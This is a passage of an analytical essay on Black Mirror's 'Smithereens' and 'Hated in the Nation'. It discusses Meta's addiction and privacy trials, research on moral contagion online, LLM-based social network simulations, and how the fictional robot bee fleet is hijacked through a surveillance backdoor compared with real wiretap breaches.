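Trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico have produced better evidence about who makes these decisions than founders' interviews can. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, saying she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

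Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on the companies' own design choices, such as autoplaying videos. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that lawyers for both companies kept asking whether the evidence strayed into content the law protects. YouTube also argued that it is a video service, not a social network. Meta's lawyers argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes.

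Zuckerberg testified in February. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. A later document listed milestones for Instagram, with the average user's daily time rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had once set goals for time spent but had since changed its approach.

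Bauer talks as if a department developed its targets while he was paying attention to other things. The emails show that Facebook's founder was much more involved with the metric and wrote the targets down himself.

Zuckerberg also decided on individual features. According to a complaint by the state of Massachusetts, several executives wanted to ban Instagram filters that imitate plastic surgery, and he vetoed the ban in 2020. He said that people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm.

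On 25 March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that this was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July. The verdict matters beyond Kaley because thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting. But it is one jury's decision in one person's case, and an appeal court may overturn it.

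A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta hid the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million. He compared Facebook and Instagram to factories whose pollution is psychological harm to children, according to WPLG's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He also ordered Meta to put warnings on its platforms, restrict its AI chatbots and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day.

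New Mexico won a far larger sum in October, in a separate case about whether Facebook had misled its users over privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 for each of nearly 44 million violations, plus 15% annual interest until it pays.

Mathew relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer. He found that the company kept making promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. He also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

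Meta's lawyers argued that a huge fine would be unconstitutional and that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw or relied on the statements. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said Meta had signalled that it would appeal, which could take three or four years. The email shows how closely a founder can involve himself in the wording and timing of one settings page, though the case was not about addictive design.

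### Whether rivals would take the users

Zuckerberg was also due to testify in Oakland, where a federal trial of American states' claims against Meta began on 18 August. The states accused the company of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL* reported that the judge had called the states' proposed penalty of $1.4 trillion "unreasonable" and Meta's $4 million "not even a slap on the hand".

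Meta settled with the states on 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify. Meta put the total at about $18 billion. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* gave the lower figure and suggested that Meta's total included a large award for Texas.

The terms are an unusually direct test of the argument about rivals. According to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), Meta agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day by default across Facebook and Instagram, block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and turn off push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days. An independent auditor will check compliance, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that most of the obligations last ten years.

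Meta owes 70% of the money, about $12.7 billion, whatever its rivals do. It owes the rest only if TikTok and YouTube accept tighter rules, including a limit of one hour a day, and make comparable payments. In its announcement, Meta (2026) said it wanted teenagers to benefit from a new industry standard "but we cannot do it alone". Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said in a statement quoted by News From The States that this is because teenagers move easily between dozens of apps.

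This argument has some merit. Suppose a teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram runs into a two-hour limit. They gain an hour if they go to bed but very little if they open TikTok, and Meta loses an hour of their attention either way. A company does less good by limiting use of its own app the more readily people switch to another.

But Meta loses the same hour of advertising whether or not the user switches to another app, at least at first. Switching makes restraint less useful but no more expensive, so it is a better argument for common rules than for doing nothing in the meantime. Over time, restraint may become more expensive too, since people follow their friends to another app and don't come back. Meta takes that danger seriously. It launched Reels, its own short-video feed, in 2020 after TikTok had become popular with young people.

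Past cuts in the time people spend on the platform have not led to an exodus. Early in 2018, Zuckerberg announced that people were spending 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook, and the company's revenue still grew by 37% that year. The alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active use of Facebook so little that a founder could run them for years before a rival noticed.

The settlement is also a strange way to recruit allies. TikTok and YouTube would have to pay billions of dollars to join, and although Meta may sincerely want them to, it saves about $5.3 billion if they stay out. Meta has accepted the two-hour limit without them. Bauer could fairly point out that lawsuits forced Meta to accept it, but Meta didn't have to wait for the whole industry.

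Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts were continuing despite the settlement, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

### What stopping would cost

Meta can afford to make its product somewhat less absorbing. It made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025. At that rate it earns Kaley's $6 million in less than an hour and the $942 million that New Mexico won over child safety in under six days. Investors "seemed to shrug off" those judgments, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The guaranteed part of the states' settlement comes to about 2% of one year's profit each year for ten years. Only the $25 billion privacy judgment is much larger, at about five months' profit.

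Zuckerberg seems to have knowingly put engagement ahead of slowing the spread of false and divisive posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's staff had suggested a way to slow them, by no longer boosting posts that the algorithm predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook had already done this for posts about politics and health, so the code existed, and Zuckerberg had the voting control to extend it to everything. According to an internal memo, he would not do so if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the metric he had introduced in 2018.

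Musk has lost far more money to get what he wanted at Twitter. Advertisers left after he took over, and by 2024 the investment company Fidelity had cut its valuation of its stake in the company by more than 70%. An owner willing to lose that much money can reshape a platform.

Sean Parker's confession is harsher than Bauer's because Parker admits he knew what he was doing. He told an audience in 2017 that the people who invented these products, including himself and Zuckerberg, "understood this consciously. And we did it anyway." He is a better witness to the early intentions than to what followed, since he stepped down as Facebook's president in 2005, before it had a news feed or a like button. Bauer remembers starting with something humbler and being surprised by what it became. Both accounts could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times, but Bauer can't use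 surprise as an excuse once he knows what his product has become.

Bauer could probably do a good deal about Smithereen but has not been willing to lose money or fight his own board to do it. Investors may really have left him little choice, as they did Dorsey, and he might lose his job if he tried. But he is already talking about giving up the job, so the threat of dismissal is a weak reason for not trying.

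Bauer doesn't tell Chris about anything he has tried, and some of the remedies are small. In 2017, the year before the episode takes place, Apple added an iPhone setting that silences notifications while the owner is driving. Smithereen could hold back notifications whenever a phone is moving at the speed of a car, and let passengers press a button to turn them back on. The company would lose some visits from passengers, and Bauer could give the order by phone from Furnace Valley.

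## How a hashtag game turns small acts into a death sentence

Bauer can at least give orders at Smithereen. Nobody with that authority over the social network appears in "Hated in the Nation", where an outsider, Scholes, runs the deadly game. He only needs people to post, so he doesn't have to touch the network's code.

### The rules

In an essay on the episode, Akella (2018), in *We Are Not in Control Anymore*, quotes enough dialogue to reconstruct the Game of Consequences:

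1. On the weekend before Jo Powers dies, automated accounts post identical messages containing #DeathTo, so that real users will notice the tag and pick it up.
2. One of these accounts, with a honeybee as its profile picture, posts a video explaining the rules. Players choose a target and post that person's name and photo with #DeathTo.
3. After 5 p.m., whoever has the most mentions dies. The video's word for this is "eliminated", which is also what happens to contestants on television.
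4. At midnight the count returns to zero.

Posts made in the evening presumably don't count, so voting lasts 17 hours a day. The game has no minimum number of votes and no way to vote to spare someone. On the first day, 63 people name Powers, about one in a million people in Britain, and this is enough to kill her. A joke counts as much as a sincere wish, much as Twitter's ranking formula gives furious and friendly replies the same weight.

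### Why each post seems harmless

Liza Bahar, the teacher who sent Powers the cake, tells the detectives, "It's a hash-tag game. It's not real." She had seen someone else use the tag, copied it and forgotten about it. She also says she was exercising her freedom of speech, though Akella points out that Powers did the same in her article.

Bahar's first excuse is mostly sound. She had no reason to think the tag could kill anyone, and without her post Powers would have had 62 mentions and would very probably have died anyway. One post changes the victim only if the two leading names are tied or one mention apart, which becomes less likely as more people play. She is in much the same position as an engineer who made one of fifty small changes to Smithereen.

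Parke doesn't take the posts seriously either. At this point she suspects Powers's husband, and she tells Coulson, "That Internet stuff drifts off like weather." VODzilla.co's *Netflix UK TV review* quotes the rest of her remark, in which she calls online abuse "half-hate" and says the hate in a marriage has "had work put in". Tess Wallander later uses the same image when she says the abuse that drove her to attempt suicide was "like having a whole weather system turn against me".

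Parke and Wallander can both be right, because Parke is describing the people who send the messages and Wallander is describing what it is like to receive them. If 880 people each spend ten seconds on a post, they spend less than two and a half hours in total. If the posts arrive evenly over 17 hours, their target gets a new one about every 70 seconds.

Readers also tend to think posts are angrier than they are. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023), researchers asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote a tweet, then asked others to judge the same tweets. The readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage, especially if they spent a lot of time following politics on social media. In further experiments, these mistakes made people think a whole group was angrier and more accepting of hostile messages.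 So a half-meant post like Bahar's could plausibly encourage someone else to write a nastier one.

Once the news links the deaths to the hashtag, players can no longer say that the game isn't real. Akella quotes their next excuse, that "someone's gotta be top of the list", so it may as well be someone who deserves it, "like a racist". Someone has to be top of the list only because people keep playing, though the excuse has some force if thousands of people will play regardless, since a vote for a worse person might save a better one.

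Angry crowds in real life also usually need someone else to act for them. Jon Ronson's book on public shaming describes Lindsey Stone, who posed for a photo in 2012 making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence and respect at Arlington National Cemetery. Clara Meades's photograph at the war memorial resembles it. Thousands of strangers who had no power to fire Stone demanded that her employer do it, and it did. Scholes, like that employer, treats a crowd's anger as an instruction.

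### From 63 people to 387,036

Coulson says that 63 people chose Powers on the first day, 223 chose Tusk on the second and 880 have chosen Meades on the third. Reactor's review reports that thousands used the tag on the first day, which conflicts with the dialogue. By Coulson's figures, the count grows by a factor of about 3.5 on the second day and 3.9 on the third, an average of about 3.74 a day.

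If that growth continued, the number after *n* more days would be 880 × 3.74ⁿ. It would reach about 172,000 after four days and 642,000 after five, passing 387,036 after roughly 4.6 days.

The story allows much less time. Meades dies on the third day and the news breaks the next morning. According to Reactor, Parke discovers the full list minutes before a 5 p.m. deadline, apparently that same day. At the earlier rate, the fourth day's leading target would have had about 3,300 mentions. The jump from 880 to 387,036 is 440-fold.

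Part of the jump arises because the early figures count people who named one target on one day, while the last counts everyone who has used the hashtag, whoever they named. The last figure includes people who were joking or merely asking about the tag, as SlashFilm's *Black Mirror's Hated In The Nation Was True-To-Life For Creator Charlie Booker* points out. But this difference can't plausibly explain the whole jump. Even if only one player in twenty named Meades, about 17,600 people would have been playing on the third day, and the total would still have had to grow 22-fold.

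News coverage could spread the game faster. Until then, most people could learn about it only from someone already posting about it, so its growth depended on the number of players. A news broadcast reaches millions of people at once. The final list contains about one in 170 British people, which is believable for a story that the whole country hears. The coverage also gives people new reasons to type the hashtag, such as asking whether it really kills. Journalists have to report the danger, but doing so helps Scholes fill his list.

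### Whether moral outrage spreads

Before the news breaks, the game grows because one person's post leads others to post. Psychologists have studied something similar on Twitter but disagree about what they found.

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words. Each additional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for other influences such as the author's number of followers. The effect compounds in their model, so four such words would roughly double the retweets (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

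They called this "moral contagion", but the emotion that spreads isn't always anger. In tweets about same-sex marriage, many of them celebratory, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) tested the finding on other tweets in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They got the same result as Brady's team on the original data, but found the effect in only two of six new collections of tweets on subjects such as COVID-19 and Brexit. When they added the original study's adjustments, the effect remained in one of those two. As a deliberately absurd test, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z, which should have no effect on sharing. The letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five they did better than moral-emotional words alone. Burton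 and colleagues concluded that huge collections of tweets contain many meaningless correlations, and that moral contagion might be one of them.

Brady, Rathje and two colleagues (2025) replied with a larger study, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They registered its methods in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to choose whichever analysis gives the result they want. They found 15% more sharing per word in 849,266 observations, and 12% when they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. The association now looks real but smaller than the first estimate. It is still only an association, and the letters X, Y and Z might well show one too in a test registered in advance.

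The result also depends on how researchers measure morality. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a work in progress, used a language model to judge whether tweets had moral framing. Tweets with moral framing spread further in seven of the nine collections tested, which came from both sides of the dispute. In the #MeToo tweets, a dictionary measure of morality was associated with 9% less sharing, and the language model's measure with 92% more. Moral framing is a broader category than moral-emotional words, so these results don't settle the original argument.

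A Chinese study is closer to Scholes's game because it compares kinds of blame. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) examined 189,872 posts on Weibo, a network similar to Twitter. When the controversy was about the conduct of individual officials, such as a police officer, each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts. The increase was only 4% for disputes over education policy, where people tend to blame the system, and for gender-based violence reposts fell by 16%. The three subjects differ in many ways besides blame, and Weibo's censors may affect what spreads. But #DeathTo always names a person, and the Weibo results suggest that this could help it spread.

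Political hostility may drive sharing more than moral language does. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports that words about the opposing political side raised sharing 6.7 times as much as moral-emotional words did. Of the four people who top Scholes's list, only Pickering, the Chancellor, is a politician.

People seem to write outraged posts partly because other users reward them for it. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People who received more likes and retweets than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 participants supported this. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already normal, users responded less to such feedback, apparently because they had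 already learned what their group expected.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) describes the same kind of learning for posting in general, using four large datasets and an experiment that varied how often people received rewards. A player who gets twenty likes for a cruel #DeathTo joke therefore has a reason to write another. Neither study shows that people who like these jokes intend to teach anyone to be cruel.

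### Whether the platform or the crowd is responsible

Milli and colleagues' experiment suggests that ranking posts makes a feed angrier than showing them in chronological order. But people might form hostile camps even without ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by simulating a very simple social network.

They created 500 artificial users, with characteristics taken from an American election survey, and used a language model to choose each user's actions. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. Each user saw ten posts at a time.

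Three familiar problems appeared:

- Users mostly followed people who shared their politics. The index of political separation averaged −0.84, which works out at about 92% of follows staying within the user's own group.
- A few users got most of the attention. The top tenth had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts.
- More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. That is weak, accounting for only about 1% of the variation, and in one of the five runs it almost disappeared.

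Half of each feed came from strangers' posts, and the simulation favoured those with many reposts, which is a crude form of engagement ranking. Larooij and Törnberg therefore overstate their result when they describe this as happening without recommendation algorithms. The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. In that version, the most popular user's followers fell from about 203 to 56, so attention was much more evenly spread, but users were still politically separated and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Of the six reforms they tried, only favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning substantially weakened that link, and it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

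Language models may also exaggerate how partisans behave, because they learned from text in which people discuss that behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other models, but all three could exaggerate in the same way. The simulation also didn't measure outrage directly.

The design could also hide some effects of ranking. Larooij and Törnberg's artificial users posted or reposted on practically every turn, so no feed could make them much more active. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports the same problem in another simulation, where choosing posts for users could raise engagement, but the effect was hard to see when users were already taking as many actions as the rules allowed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check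 whether their results hold when they change details such as feed size and how much each artificial user remembers.

Other simulations suggest that the platform's design matters too. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), written partly by Meta researchers, simulated 13,835 users reacting to real posts from X. Moving reliable news to the top of the feed increased engagement with it more than adding extra news or attaching a celebrity's name did. The researchers compared only the extra-news result with an experiment on people, and the two effects were in the same direction. If position matters that much for news, it probably also affects how much people engage with abuse.

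Even if Larooij and Törnberg are right, the platforms still bear some responsibility. They blame the way reposting brings people followers, and companies built the repost and follow buttons, as Wetherell built the retweet button for Twitter. Companies also decide how easily users can spread their anger and what users gain by doing so. Scholes's game needs little from the network beyond public posts and a hashtag that anyone can count, so it could work in a purely chronological feed.

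### The missing network

Nobody in the episode seems to run the social network, so weather is a natural metaphor for it, and viewers can blame only the players or Scholes. Reactor's review accordingly concludes that "it's not the technology's fault" and that human nature is our downfall. In Doux Reviews, Josie Kafka objected that the plot simplifies what online communication has changed by blaming social media and then finding one individual behind all the problems.

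In *There's no cure for the Internet*, Novák attributes people's willingness to keep playing after the news breaks partly to social media and devices "designed to be addicting", which exploit the fear of missing out. This is plausible, but nothing in the plot shows how the network's design affects the players, whereas in "Smithereens" Bauer describes a department devoted almost entirely to influencing users through design.

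The omission also rules out an obvious remedy, which is to hide the hashtag. According to Akella, Pickering considers shutting down the internet to save himself, but nobody seems to think of this much easier step. Real networks have rules against such posts. In October 2020, when President Trump was in hospital with COVID-19, Twitter reminded users that it didn't allow tweets wishing for anyone's death and would remove them. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a congresswoman who had received many such tweets, replied, "you mean to tell us you could've done this the whole time?"

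A social network could easily miss 63 posts on the first day. By the fourth day the hashtag is national news, and moderators could remove it from search and stop people from posting it. Players might then misspell it, as Instagram users did after the company restricted hashtags promoting eating disorders (Chancellor et al., 2016). But the misspellings would split the count, and many people who only wanted to ask about the hashtag wouldn't bother to misspell it.

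Scholes controls the drones, so he could kill Pickering even if the network blocked the hashtag. But he needs people to put themselves on his list by using the hashtag, and most of the 387,036 probably did so after the news broke. If the network had blocked it that morning, most of them might have lived.

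## How Granular's robot bees are taken over, and why switching them off fails

Blocking the hashtag would have kept most people off Scholes's list, but he would still have had the drones. He could take control of them because of choices Granular and the government had made before he killed anyone. The police then tried to regain control using a tool they had found on his hard drive.

### Building the drones

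Nobody in "Hated in the Nation" explains why the bees died out. When Parke visits Granular and says it's a shame the drones are necessary, an employee answers that the alternative was an environmental catastrophe. Novák thinks this answer avoids the question of who was responsible, and sees a vicious circle in using technology to repair what technology largely destroyed. The employee is probably right about the alternative, at least by the time Granular got involved, but governments could have acted earlier. In 2018 the European Union banned outdoor use of three pesticides because they endanger bees, and Greenpeace has argued for spending money on preventing bee deaths instead of on robots. Viewers never learn whether the government in the story tried anything like this.

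Granular's most consequential design choice was to let the drones multiply. In the dialogue Novák quotes, the drones build hives that work like 3D printers, and the hives print more drones, which build more hives. If each hive produced one new hive a month, a single hive would become 4,096 within a year. Replication on this scale is how one company could replace a whole country's bees, but it also copies any weakness in the design into every drone. Making the drones in a factory would have been slower and more expensive, but Granular could then have halted production or changed the design.

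Granular only monitors the drones, and nobody steers them from flower to flower. The media theorist Eugene Thacker remarks that a swarm by definition has no central control. Novák draws on this to argue that the attempt to impose control left the drones open to hacking.

If the drones accepted no orders after leaving the hive, nobody could hijack the whole fleet at once, but Granular couldn't recall them either, even if a software fault made them dangerous. Any command that lets Granular stop every drone remotely will also work for an intruder who can pass for Granular. Parke and Coulson's early theory is that the hijacker used a remote controller meant for diagnosing faults, which any company might build for legitimate reasons.

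Real robotic pollinators are far less capable. In 2019 a version of Harvard University's RoboBee flew without a power cable for less than a second, under lamps about three times as bright as sunlight. In January 2025 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that an insect-sized robot had hovered for almost 17 minutes, but it drew its power through a wire. They hope such robots will eventually pollinate crops. The main obstacle is energy, because a battery that could drive the wings for long is too heavy for them to lift.

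The machines that growers have used are bigger and stay on the ground. The Israeli company Arugga, for example, built a wheeled robot that drives along rows of greenhouse tomatoes and shakes the flowers with puffs of air, a job growers usually leave to bumblebees. In 2026, a bee-sized drone that can work outdoors all day on its own power is still a long way off, and a hive that prints more of them is even further off.

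### The government's condition

Granular needed public money, and the government wanted something in return. Akella quotes Li explaining that no government would spend billions just because a scientist recommended it and it won a couple of hundred green votes. "They saw an opportunity to get more, they took it," Li says. According to Kwon in *Black Mirror's "Hated in the Nation"*, the government got facial recognition in every drone, and the security services got access to what the drones saw.

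Kwon, a student on a Melbourne course about AI and the law, calls this *function creep*, the spread of a technology from its stated purpose to others. The term fits the public's experience, since people were told about pollination and got surveillance as well. But function creep usually happens gradually, as when police start asking for data that a company collected for billing. Here the government demanded surveillance before it would pay for pollination, so somebody could have refused at that point.

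Li talks as if there had been no such moment. Novák notes that Li treats spying as an unavoidable side effect of the drones and justifies it by saying that people want to be safe. A drone needs a camera to find a flower, but officials chose to add facial recognition and image transmission, which it doesn't need for that task.

The public had no chance to refuse the surveillance because it was secret. Whoever approved the release of millions of flying robots presumably weighed up the danger to wildlife, aircraft and people. But unless they knew the bees could recognise faces, they would not have considered what a murderer could do with that ability. The secrecy therefore also hid the risks from anyone outside the project who might have spotted them. Rumours did get out. Early in the investigation, Coulson mentions that some people think the government uses the bees for spying, and Parke makes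 fun of her for believing people on the internet.

When the episode came out, a New Statesman article compared the bees with Britain's Investigatory Powers Bill and criticised how few people cared about the bill. The bill became law the following month, and it lets the government order companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied to people's data.

Apple reportedly received an order of this kind in early 2025, for access to encrypted backups. In February it withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British customers, saying it had never built a backdoor and never would. This was only a partial refusal, because those customers lost protection. But Apple could risk a quarrel with the British government because it had the rest of the world to sell to, whereas Granular seems to have had only one customer, which paid for everything.

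### What Sjoberg knew

Sjoberg knew about the surveillance. *Privacy in Black Mirror*, a blog post about the ethics of the episode, says viewers can't tell whether he should have exposed it without knowing why he went along. He may have decided that losing pollination was worse than being watched, or he may have just wanted the money for his project.

If he agreed for the sake of the bees, he had a serious reason, because refusing might have meant no drones at all, or the same drones from a less scrupulous engineer. But he could still have set conditions. He could have asked for cameras that couldn't identify anyone, or insisted on separate equipment for the surveillance so that a failure in one system wouldn't spread to the other, but nothing suggests that he tried.

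Sjoberg's silence during the investigation is harder to excuse. By the time the police take Clara Meades to the safe house, two people are dead and he knows that someone is hijacking his drones. He and Li also know about the facial recognition, but neither tells Parke or Coulson, who work it out only after Meades has died in front of them. If they had known, they could at least have covered her face, though this might not have saved her, since Novák points out that a drone has been hiding in their car.

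### A backdoor that worked both ways

A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a system, built for one party, that others may find and use. Akella uses a line from the episode, "That Backdoor Worked Both Ways", as the heading for a discussion of surveillance, and argues that the drones became instruments of terrorism because the government had them built for surveillance. Scholes was the third party to use the drones, after Granular, which directed their work, and the government, which watched through their cameras.

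The surveillance and the hijacking are easier to assess separately, though critics often treat them as a single failure. Frame Rated, for instance, says that a government backdoor let someone exploit the robots, and connects this to arguments about access to smartphones. Scholes needed a way to command the drones and a way to find his victims. The government's demand clearly gave him facial recognition, which let him find Powers, Tusk and Meades. It's less clear that he needed the government's access to take command, because he had worked on the system and knew it well, and Granular presumably had its own ways of sending instructions to the drones. A disgruntled programmer like him could have hijacked them even if the project had only been for pollination.

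It is also unclear whether the drones used facial recognition in the massacre. Reactor's review says that Scholes used facial records to target everyone on the list, but the list contains phone identification numbers, and Caemeron Crain, in a recap for TV Obsessive, thinks the drones followed the phones. If Crain is right, removing facial recognition might not have stopped the drones from carrying out the massacre, but it would have spoiled the daily game, without which Scholes would have had no list.

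Granular also had a chance to stop Scholes. A company can change its keys and passwords when an engineer leaves, and can require two people to approve any command to the whole fleet. These precautions don't always work against someone who helped write the software. Kwon attributes the disaster partly to the directors' naive faith in autonomous machines, and suggests that the drones could have caused havoc even without Scholes. They might have, but in the story they apparently pollinate flowers without hurting anyone until he interferes.

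Once Scholes takes control, Sjoberg can do very little. He sees a hive vanish from his display and phones Coulson to warn her, but the line breaks up. When he tries to expel Scholes from the system, Scholes locks him out. By the afternoon Meades dies, Sjoberg can no longer give the bees orders, as he could while they were being designed, funded and built.

### Wiretaps in Greece and the United States

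Smith (2019), in *On Killer Bees and GCHQ*, connects the story to Britain's electronic intelligence agency and to PRISM, an American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A leaked slide listed providers such as Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, and the types of data the government could expect to receive, including emails, videos and stored files. The companies denied giving the government direct access to their servers. Smith takes the slide as evidence of how much state surveillance depends on data feeds from companies. Granular has a similar arrangement with the security services, but PRISM is not an example of an outsider using the same feed.

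Vodafone's telephone exchanges in Greece contained software for lawful wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly switched it on and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the break-in for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007. Vodafone hadn't started using the wiretapping functions itself, so it hadn't installed the equipment that would have kept a record of taps. Like Scholes, the intruders didn't have to invent a way to spy on people because the manufacturer had already built one in.

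The best-known recent example, though less straightforward, involves American phone companies, which a 1994 law requires to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies and might have reached their wiretap systems. On 13 November the FBI and CISA (2024), the American government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed a "broad and significant" spying campaign. According to their statement, the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

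That last item suggests why wiretap systems attract spies. China could use a list of the people the FBI is monitoring to learn which of its agents the Americans had found. But the two agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. The hackers may have entered elsewhere and found those systems later. So Salt Typhoon is good evidence that access built for the police is worth stealing, but weaker evidence that such access makes a network easier to break into. The networks had many other problems. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had received a warning about their "perilous" security two years before the attack became public.

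Police forces reasonably reply that they solve serious crimes with wiretaps and that a court has to approve each one. A phone company can also log every tap, limit who may start one and separate the equipment from the rest of the network. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. The government in "Hated in the Nation" would struggle to defend its surveillance the same way, because nobody needed a court's permission to watch someone with a bee.

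### Why nobody grounds the fleet earlier

The safest time to switch off the drones is before Scholes takes all of them. After Powers's death the police know that a drone has killed someone, and after Tusk's death they know the first wasn't a freak accident. Sjoberg still controls nearly the whole fleet at this stage.

Novák writes that the bees cannot be turned off because doing so would cause instant ecological breakdown. Akella notes that the drones seem to have disappeared after the massacre and speculates that an environmental catastrophe follows. Frame Rated writes that the things people need to survive are used against them.

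The word "instant" is too strong, at least for food. Wheat, rice and maize don't need insects, because the wind pollinates them or they pollinate themselves. In 2016 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, attributed 5–8% of the world's crop production by volume directly to animal pollination. The loss would fall mainly on fruit, nuts and some vegetables, so diets would get worse and prices would rise, but most of the calories would remain. Wild plants would suffer more, because nearly 90% of flowering species depend at least partly on animals for pollination. Many other animals eat those plants or their seeds.

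This damage builds up over seasons. If the drones stay in their hives for two days, an orchard in full bloom may lose some of its crop, and a field of wheat will lose nothing. So Britain in the story could easily do without its drones for a weekend, though not for a year. That dependence was a reason to practise short shutdowns and keep something in reserve, but the officials treated it as a reason never to switch the drones off.

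Shutting down a machine is easier when others can do its work. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. American airlines lost a great deal of money during the 20 months they couldn't fly it, but they had other aircraft. The government in "Hated in the Nation" has no such reserve, because it has bought only one kind of bee.

### Li's decision

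Li presses the button minutes before the 5 p.m. deadline on the fourth day, although Parke and Coulson beg him not to.

Li's decision looks worse the more carefully one calculates the expected deaths. If he waits, the drones will probably kill Pickering. If he presses the button, nobody dies if the tool is genuine, but 387,036 people die if it is a trap. If the chance of a trap is *p*, pressing leads to an average of 387,036 × *p* deaths, compared with one if he waits. Pressing is therefore worse whenever *p* is above 1 in 387,036, or about 0.00026%.

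Li could have been 99% sure the tool was genuine and still have been wrong to use it. A 1% chance of a trap means about 3,870 deaths on average. At one death a day, the Game of Consequences would take more than ten years to kill that many people.

But this calculation assumes that waiting endangers only Pickering. Scholes had already locked Sjoberg out and shown that he could send whole hives where he liked. If he meant to kill everyone on the list, he may have been able to do it whether or not Li pressed anything. If *s* is the chance that he would kill them all even if Li waited, the expected deaths from waiting are 387,036 × *s* + 1, and pressing is worse only if *p* is greater than *s* + 1/387,036. In practice, this means the tool has to be more likely to set off a massacre than Scholes is to carry one out anyway.

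| Chance that the tool is a trap | Chance that Scholes attacks anyway | Expected deaths if Li presses | Expected deaths if Li waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 3,870 | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 193,518 | 38,705 |
| 50% | 90% | 193,518 | 348,333 |

The bottom row is the best defence of Li. If Scholes was almost certain to attack, even an unreliable shutdown tool was worth trying.

The plot gives mixed evidence about what he would have done. He had commanded the fleet since the day before but hadn't used it against the people on the list, and according to Reactor he changed his appearance after someone pressed the button, as if he had been waiting for it. He may have needed the police to run his software for technical reasons, or he may have been able to attack at any time but wanted the authorities to do it for him. He also had a reason to delay that was unrelated to Li, since the list was growing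 all day.

The evidence for a trap was much better. The police had found the hideout from a location tag in a selfie, a strange mistake for a man who had outwitted everyone at Granular. His manifesto was about making people face the consequences of what they say. And there was no obvious reason why a tool for switching off drones would need a list of 387,036 people who had posted a hashtag.

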